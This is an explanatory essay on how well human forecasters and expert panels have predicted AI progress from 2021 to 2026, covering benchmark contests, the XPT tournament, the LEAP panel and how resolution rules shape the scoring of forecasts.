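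*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests that the missing experiment could take four forecasters under six hours, covering 70 questions at 20 minutes each. A random draw would determine whether they multiplied the probabilities of separate steps or forecast as they otherwise would. The results on these short-term questions would be weak evidence about chains of steps that stretch over decades, but they could show whether the probabilities people get by multiplying are systematically too low.

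### Choosing sub-questions by how much they would matter

All these methods try to make the main estimate more accurate. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute instead use sub-questions to find out what would change a forecaster's mind. Their main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked for events that had at least a 10% chance and would noticeably change the interviewee's answer. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with exact resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

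A question's value is how much its answer can be expected to change the forecast. One simple formula, among several, measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), so a forecaster at 10% on the main question has an uncertainty of 0.09. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 30%. To be consistent, the forecaster must drop to 5% if it doesn't happen. Learning whether the event happens then reduces the expected uncertainty to 0.08, a drop of about 11%. For an event that would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the drop is about 3%.

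McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best question in the set, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. A question about revenue from deep learning removed 1.7%, and a popular platform question about machines matching human intelligence removed 0.14%.

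These figures suggest that most popular AI questions would barely change a long-range forecast, and that even the best narrow questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The figures are rough, because they come from eight people who were relatively sceptical about the risk and spent no more than a minute on each forecast. Experts seemed to give more weight to whether researchers had managed to align AI with human intentions, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harms. The choice of sub-questions therefore depends on who is choosing. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters can put their own probabilities into another person's tree and look at the resulting forecast, which helps separate disagreements about the structure from disagreements about the numbers.

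The scores also depend on the forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds. If Yudkowsky is right that imagined evidence moves people less than real evidence, the forecasters may have underestimated how much the answers to some of these questions would change their views. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this when questions begin to resolve in 2030 by comparing the forecasters' actual revisions with the ones they predicted.

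## Tournament forecasts made one to four years ahead, 2021 to 2025

Outcomes are already known for two contests from 2021 and 2022. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their medians. The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each year's question.

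The two best-known benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from American high-school competitions, on which computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the system. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. A low forecast for MATH had some expert support. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2023), the benchmark's creators had seen accuracy rise very slowly with model size and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

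| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Their median forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the 2022 score almost matched their median for 2025. Steinhardt had initially found that 2025 figure surprisingly high. By 2025, the best models were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

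The first miss was so large because of when Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%. The announcement happened to come on the day the question closed. If it had come a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, the pay was poor, and most forecasters had more practice with geopolitics than with AI. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group that includes Sempere and that used software without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores in 2026 would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

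Sarma and colleagues say the contest showed that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, but the evidence about experts is weaker than that suggests. Steinhardt based his impression of what experts expected in the first year on informal hallway conversations (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Hypermind was open to anyone who signed up, so its results do not reflect superforecasters alone. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were about right, though the one for altered images was slightly too high.

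### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the scores for June 2023, and published the forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The table compares the group's medians with the two forecasting platforms' medians that month. The trend baseline adds a year of progress at the recent rate of 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU.

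| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend | 85.1% | about 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Hypermind forecasters had corrected their MATH forecasts, raising their median for 2023 from 21% to 64.1%, but they had not done the same for MMLU, where the outcome again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt noticed the problem and published his reasoning a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts. A model called Chinchilla had the best MMLU score, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the test. Combining the strengths of the two would give about 74.2%, more than the Hypermind median for a year later. One participant in the contest thought that its forecasters were less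 informed than others, and that the software's display of current scores may have pulled their answers down.

Steinhardt's own forecasts did well. The outcomes were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. But with only two questions, luck could easily explain this result.

His MATH forecast also shows how a forecast can be built by adding up separate parts. In one of several approaches, he listed possible improvements and guessed how many points each might add: about 8 for a better way of choosing among a model's answers, 5 for more training on mathematics, 4 for a better-trained base model, 3 to 5 for better prompting, and a couple for a larger model. Afterwards, he attributed about 8 points of the actual gain to training on step-by-step worked solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between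 model size and data, and 2 to additional data, and subtracted 1 because the new model had seen less mathematics.

This breakdown is partly guesswork, but if it is roughly right, he got close to the total while being wrong about several parts. The largest item on his list, a better way of choosing among answers, contributed nothing. Researchers had gained about 10 points from it, but they had used training data that the contest's rules excluded. Step-by-step solutions added more than expected, which helped make up the difference.

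The outcome of a narrow question can also depend heavily on its rules. The excluded result would have added 10 points, raising the official MATH score to nearly 80%. In August 2023, shortly after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Commenters disagreed about whether such a score should count. One objected that a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

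### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in various fields, made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and earned rewards both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

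The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Two were again about MATH and MMLU, and a third was about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension for long texts. The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

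| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Ignorance of recent progress can't fully explain these numbers. Google announced Minerva four months before the tournament closed, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just achieved. The warning had some effect, and they later raised their forecasts considerably, but still not enough. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better in the first stage simply because more of them had already heard about Minerva.

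The experts were overconfident. Their median for the MATH score in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. In August 2023, the Metaculus forecast implied about a 15% chance that the score would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. For the MMLU score, it implied a 30% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters'.

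### Costs, computing and climate technology

The tournament asked forecasters to predict the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 (*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). The institute later compared such forecasts with the inputs of models that calculate a date for transformative AI. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. By October 2024, Metaculus had settled a similar question, *Most expensive AI training run by year*, at $178 million, about five times as much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at around $200 million.

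The forecasts for 2030 look worse. As Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023, both groups expected the most expensive training run of that year to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Companies had already reached or passed the top of that range by early 2025. The experts started with much higher figures but lowered them after discussion, which moved them further from the truth, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Participants who expected low spending argued that companies were cutting costs, that a shortage of training text would keep models small, and that cheaper computing would offset any growth in size. Planned Obsolescence predicted that the largest run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025, which was too high if GPT-4.5 is a fair guide, though other companies may have spent more than OpenAI did on that model.

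The tournament also had questions about the price of computation and about algorithmic efficiency, but the institute's summary leaves out their outcomes. The answers to both can depend heavily on definitions. Sempere notes that the price per operation doubles if a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation instead of two, and that it also depends on numerical precision. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the maker's chips, it isn't clear what the chips cost. The efficiency question measured progress since 2012 in training systems to classify images, although the surprises of this period came from language models.

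The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were about 30 and 60 times the actual amount.

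The same people, using the same methods, expected too little progress on AI and too much on climate. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about the technologies they study as much as knowledge of them. Across all resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

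### Why simple baselines did so well

The participants had some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat the no-change baseline or the trend baseline.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to about the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat the trend. Medians help because individual errors partly cancel, but they can't remove an error that most people share, and most people's forecasts on AI were too low.

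The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the baselines' success to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On carbon capture, for instance, the human median forecasts were off by at least 0.31 million tonnes. A forecast of no growth would have been off by at most about 0.01 million tonnes, unless the industry had been shrinking.

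The no-change forecast did very badly on AI benchmarks. In Steinhardt's second round, it was 19 points too low on both MMLU and MATH, worse than any of the human medians. The trend forecast did better. On MMLU it matched Steinhardt's forecast and easily beat the Hypermind median, but on MATH it was more than 15 points too high because it assumed that a jump caused by one new model would repeat. Steinhardt avoided this mistake by looking at other benchmarks, where progress usually slowed after a large early gain, and assuming that MATH scores would rise about 60% as fast as before. In the first round, MATH was only months old, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

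The success of no-change forecasts on 38 questions would therefore be weak evidence that they will do well on the next 38. Sempere's point about pandemics also applies to the tournament's questions on nuclear war. Sempere suspects, too, that forecasters have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation. Forecasters who habitually expected little change would have done well on most of the XPT questions and badly on the Olympiad.

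### How much the AI misses prove

Most of these narrow questions concerned a single published number. Yet superforecasters put the odds against the Olympiad result at more than 40 to 1 three years before it happened. A precise question makes a bad forecast easy to identify, but the number is easy to forecast only if the process behind it continues as before. These misses don't show that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are more reliable than narrow ones.

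Four questions may be too few to judge anyone's skill, especially if one cause affected all four outcomes. Suppose each percentage in the XPT table is the chance that forecasters gave to at least as much progress as occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would then average about 50% in the long run. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would have about one chance in 1,000 of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and one in 25 of an average as low as the experts' 24.6%. If the questions always moved together, they would count as a single question, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances lie somewhere between these two cases. The superforecasters' record looks bad on most assumptions, but the experts could have been unlucky.

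The questions probably shared a cause. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and later versions of the same technology solved the Olympiad problems. In Steinhardt's first round, the two benchmarks that didn't depend on language models produced no comparable surprise. According to Planned Obsolescence, the researcher surveys led by Katja Grace show a similar pattern. AI researchers' predictions from 2016 were too slow for language and programming but too fast for games and robotics. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

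Earlier forecasts also make it less certain that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. A review of Metaculus's AI forecasts, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community tended to expect more progress than occurred. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective* used this result to argue that MATH and MMLU shouldn't change one's views much. The commenter granted that these two were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but didn't think they clearly outweighed the rest. That position was reasonable in 2022. The XPT results have since weakened it, though less than four separate surprises would have.

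Narrow forecasts let people learn from their mistakes. In 2021 Steinhardt thought a forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 was surprisingly high. A year later, after seeing the outcome and working out why he had been wrong, he made a forecast for 2023 that missed by less than four points. He may have improved partly because the score had less room to rise from 50% than from 7%. Feedback didn't help everyone equally. The XPT superforecasters had four months to take Minerva into account but still gave the MATH score that followed less than a one-in-ten chance.

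## Forecasts made months to two years ahead, 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, forecasters could study why their predecessors had been so wrong about MATH and MMLU. That December the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, was asking its readers to predict several measures of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most came through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, usually no more than five years. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

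| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's risk level: cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of medium | Medium |
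| OpenAI's risk level: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance of high | High |
| OpenAI's risk level: persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of high | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| OpenAI's risk level: model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of medium | Medium |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

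Two of the starting values changed while people were answering. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. So only some people had seen o3's results when they answered.

### How much of the benchmark progress the median foresaw

Gaining ten points is usually harder at 85% than at 50%. One way to allow for this is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the Cybench score rose from −0.62 to 1.52, a gain of 2.14. The median forecast was 0.49, a gain of 1.11, or about half the actual gain. The forecast gain was about three quarters of the actual gain on OSWorld, 96% of it on FrontierMath (counting from the 24% start), and about twice the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. The results are similar in percentage points, at 57% for Cybench,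 74% for OSWorld, 96% for FrontierMath and 177% for SWE-bench Verified.

A score of 1 on RE-Bench means matching a strong human solution, and a model can do better than that, so scores are not capped at 100%. In the benchmark's own units, the gain the forecasters expected was 94% of the actual gain. Two of the five medians were therefore nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. These errors are much more ordinary than the earlier ones on MATH and MMLU.

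Some of the outcomes are uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%. The forecasters would have predicted 85% of the gain if the first figure had been right. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two newer models might have scored higher. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and its model solved 32 of those 39.

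A few dozen people explained their answers. On Cybench, many wrote that the tasks looked hard, and they didn't extrapolate the recent trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since skill at hacking competitions could suggest that a model was dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, people reasoned that companies were competing for the top score and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%. In its own runs, models have collectively solved 87% of the problems, so flawed problems probably didn't keep scores near 81%.

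The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were not informative. For the three that resolved, the median probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The largest error was on biological and similar weapons, where many forecasters doubted that a model could really help people with only basic training. OpenAI assigns these levels, so forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

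### Revenue and public concern

The revenue question was about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The outcome was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date. It used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the old starting value accounts for about half of the error on a log scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

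The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the survey, predicted $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra admits misreading the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. Cotra thinks the misreading did no harm, because the forecast came from multiplying the starting value by a plausible growth factor. Among the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, Epoch AI found nine who clearly meant annualised revenue and two who clearly meant the full year's revenue.

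Public concern about technology rose much less than forecasters expected. A no-change forecast would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by almost 1.4. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on such effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate. That may be true of public opinion, but the companies' revenue had recently grown fast, and forecasters still expected growth to slow.

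### The expert panel's forecasts

The LEAP panel has better credentials than the AI Digest's readers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts of the kind that policymakers consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Few of their questions have closed, but some forecasts have already proved too low.

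| Quantity | Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% to 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
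| AI-assisted share of US work at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Several of these outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic.

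The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation, but AI passed that level more than three years early. Todd predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the score was already about 40% at the end of 2025. About eight months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest's readers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so more time and data did not guarantee a better forecast.

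The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. When the survey ran, each of the best four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

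A test of only 15 problems leaves a lot of room for luck. If the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of them about one time in 20. The record is also the highest score among many models, which makes five correct answers even less surprising. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that well less than once in 2,000 attempts, so if Todd's figure is right, luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the forecast and the score.

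The panel's two median forecasts of time horizons may both be wrong, which becomes clear only when they are compared. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Together, these forecasts imply a doubling about every three years, whereas the horizon had recently doubled every four to six months. The two medians need not come from the same experts, but the panel as a whole seems to have expected an abrupt slowdown. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the public expected this in 2037. Todd forecast six hours for the end of 2026 and considers that on track.

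The apparent miss on AI-assisted work probably comes from the starting value panelists saw. Murphy and colleagues report that this value, 2%, came from an early version of an economics paper. Most panelists predicted that the share would double from there. A revised version of the paper put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share rose only about 1.4-fold from that midpoint, and panelists overestimated its growth while underestimating its level.

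### How the companies count revenue

The companies' reported revenue also depends on accounting. When a cloud provider sells access to a model and keeps part of the price, the developer can report either the full sale or only its own share. Anthropic reports the full sale. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than the widely quoted $70 billion, because that figure included an upward adjustment to match Anthropic's method. Anyone forecasting the two companies' combined revenue therefore has to know which method each will use.

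Even counted the other way, the total would probably exceed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September at around $65 billion, which with $50 billion for OpenAI makes $115 billion. If counting the other way reduced Anthropic's figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total would still be about $96 billion. Anthropic's proportion could be different, but revenue also had three more months to grow before the question closed.

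Even forecasters who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high, though he expects the outcome to fall inside his interval.

### Forecasts that fail early are nearly always too low

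Todd wrote his assessment before most of the questions had closed, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast has proved too low as soon as the score passes it, even if the deadline is years away. Nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline arrives. Any list of failed forecasts drawn up in October 2026 will therefore contain too large a share of underestimates.

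Some of the panel's other forecasts could still prove too high. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on LEAP, expected 2.2%, which fits the share continuing to double each year from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by this point.

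The published medians also don't show whether individual forecasters were overconfident. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, far above the experts' median of 33%. Many forecasters can therefore have been right, or at least have allowed for a high outcome, even when the median was too low.

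Todd reports that three of his five forecasts fell inside his intervals and that the other two forecasts were much too low. LEAP asks panelists for their 25th and 75th percentiles. If those are the intervals he means, a calibrated forecaster would expect half the outcomes to fall inside, and three of five is as close to half as possible. The result would be poor only if he meant wider intervals.

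Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first step is 0.71 and the second is 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and predicts another two-point rise will badly underestimate the next result. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

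### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered a prize for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially assist in solving it. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

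The more hopeful forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the prize problems within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Sceptics replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a prize problem can take a whole career. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

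Other sceptics based their forecasts on the rules for resolving the question. The question writers counted a problem as solved only when the institute recognised the solution. As Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, recognition requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore needed a published solution by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. Mayland put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

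AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about two months after the period Hassabis had named, although OpenAI published the solution, not his company, Google DeepMind. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, settled a second Millennium Prize Problem. Neither solution can satisfy the two-year rule before autumn 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve "no".

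| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score under the institute's rule | Brier score if a solution had been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Both forecasts will score very well, though they would have scored very badly if the question were resolved by its plain meaning. But the right-hand column is unfair to Mayland, because his 2% was a forecast about the rule. His 40% for 2030 is better evidence of what he expected of AI. Under the same rule, that forecast required a published solution by the end of 2028, so he must have thought this had at least a 40% chance of happening. The median expert's 20% implies a minimum only half as high.

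The experts' 10% for 2027 is hard to explain if they had read the rule, because it implies a one-in-ten chance that a solution would be published within about four months and then recognised by the institute as soon as the two years were up. More likely, many of them were forecasting when the problem would be solved and ignoring the prize procedure. In that case the median combines answers to two different questions, and some of the apparent disagreement about AI came from reading the question differently.

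The 2030 question has the same defect. A journal could publish the Navier–Stokes solution in 2027 and the institute could recognise it in 2029, but the answer will be "no" if the process takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture. The experts' 20% would score 0.04 in that case and 0.64 if the institute acts in time, so their score now depends little on AI's ability at mathematics.

Changing how a question resolves doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of the ability it is about. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to have worked independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to have published the proof, though it doesn't require the Clay institute's approval. At one point, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. LEAP's question would have counted substantial assistance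 from AI, so a solution that humans and AI reached together could satisfy it but not Metaculus' question.

A much milder example is the forecast of when AI would beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares AI systems with people at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected this to happen by 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. But de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable, not that AI has won.

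Resolution rules don't explain every bad forecast about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, roughly 28 years too late. He also calls his own 7% forecast for the end of 2027 "woefully off", and it was, as a forecast of what AI could do. But if he was answering LEAP's question, he will get an excellent Brier score.

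Question writers could avoid much of this by asking separately about the prize and about the first proof that a computer checks or a named panel of specialists accepts. The difference between the two answers would show how much of each forecast was about mathematics.

### A flaw in forecasting or one surprise

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly. He writes that methods which work in other fields seem to break down for AI, and that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and a solution arrived within months. They were presumably forecasting the solution itself, because even 5% would have been far too high under the Clay institute's rule for recognizing one. But Alexander also reports that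 some experts don't think there is a problem with AI forecasting at all.

The correlation between the questions gives those experts some support. Suppose a well-calibrated group's median forecast is too low half the time, and the median of a group that tends to underestimate is too low 80% of the time. Ten independent underestimates in a row would be about 110 times as likely from the second group as from the first. If all ten had the same cause, they would be only 1.6 times as likely. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the prize problems all depend on the same few models, and revenue does too, less directly.

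A shared cause is a weaker explanation for errors that repeat from year to year, because forecasters see each year's results before making the next forecasts. On the same assumptions, four independent years of underestimates would favour a habit of underestimating by about 6.6 to 1. The LEAP panel provides some direct evidence of slow learning. By early 2026 its members could have known that AI had already reached their 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, but in April and May their median forecast for the time horizon was still below what the recent trend implied.

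However, forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts for MATH in 2023 were slightly too high, and the AI Digest's readers were nearly right on two benchmarks for 2025 and too high on a third. These results fit better with the specific mistake of expecting fast progress to slow to its earlier rate than with a general inability to forecast AI.

People who avoided that mistake have done better on technical questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted how the years to 2026 would go. The essay's technical predictions largely held up, including the arrival of chatbots and then agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Nardo credits Kokotajlo's willingness to extend straight lines on logarithmic graphs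 even when the results sounded like science fiction. But this is a single essay, remembered because it did well, and competing forecasts from 2021 have had no comparable review.

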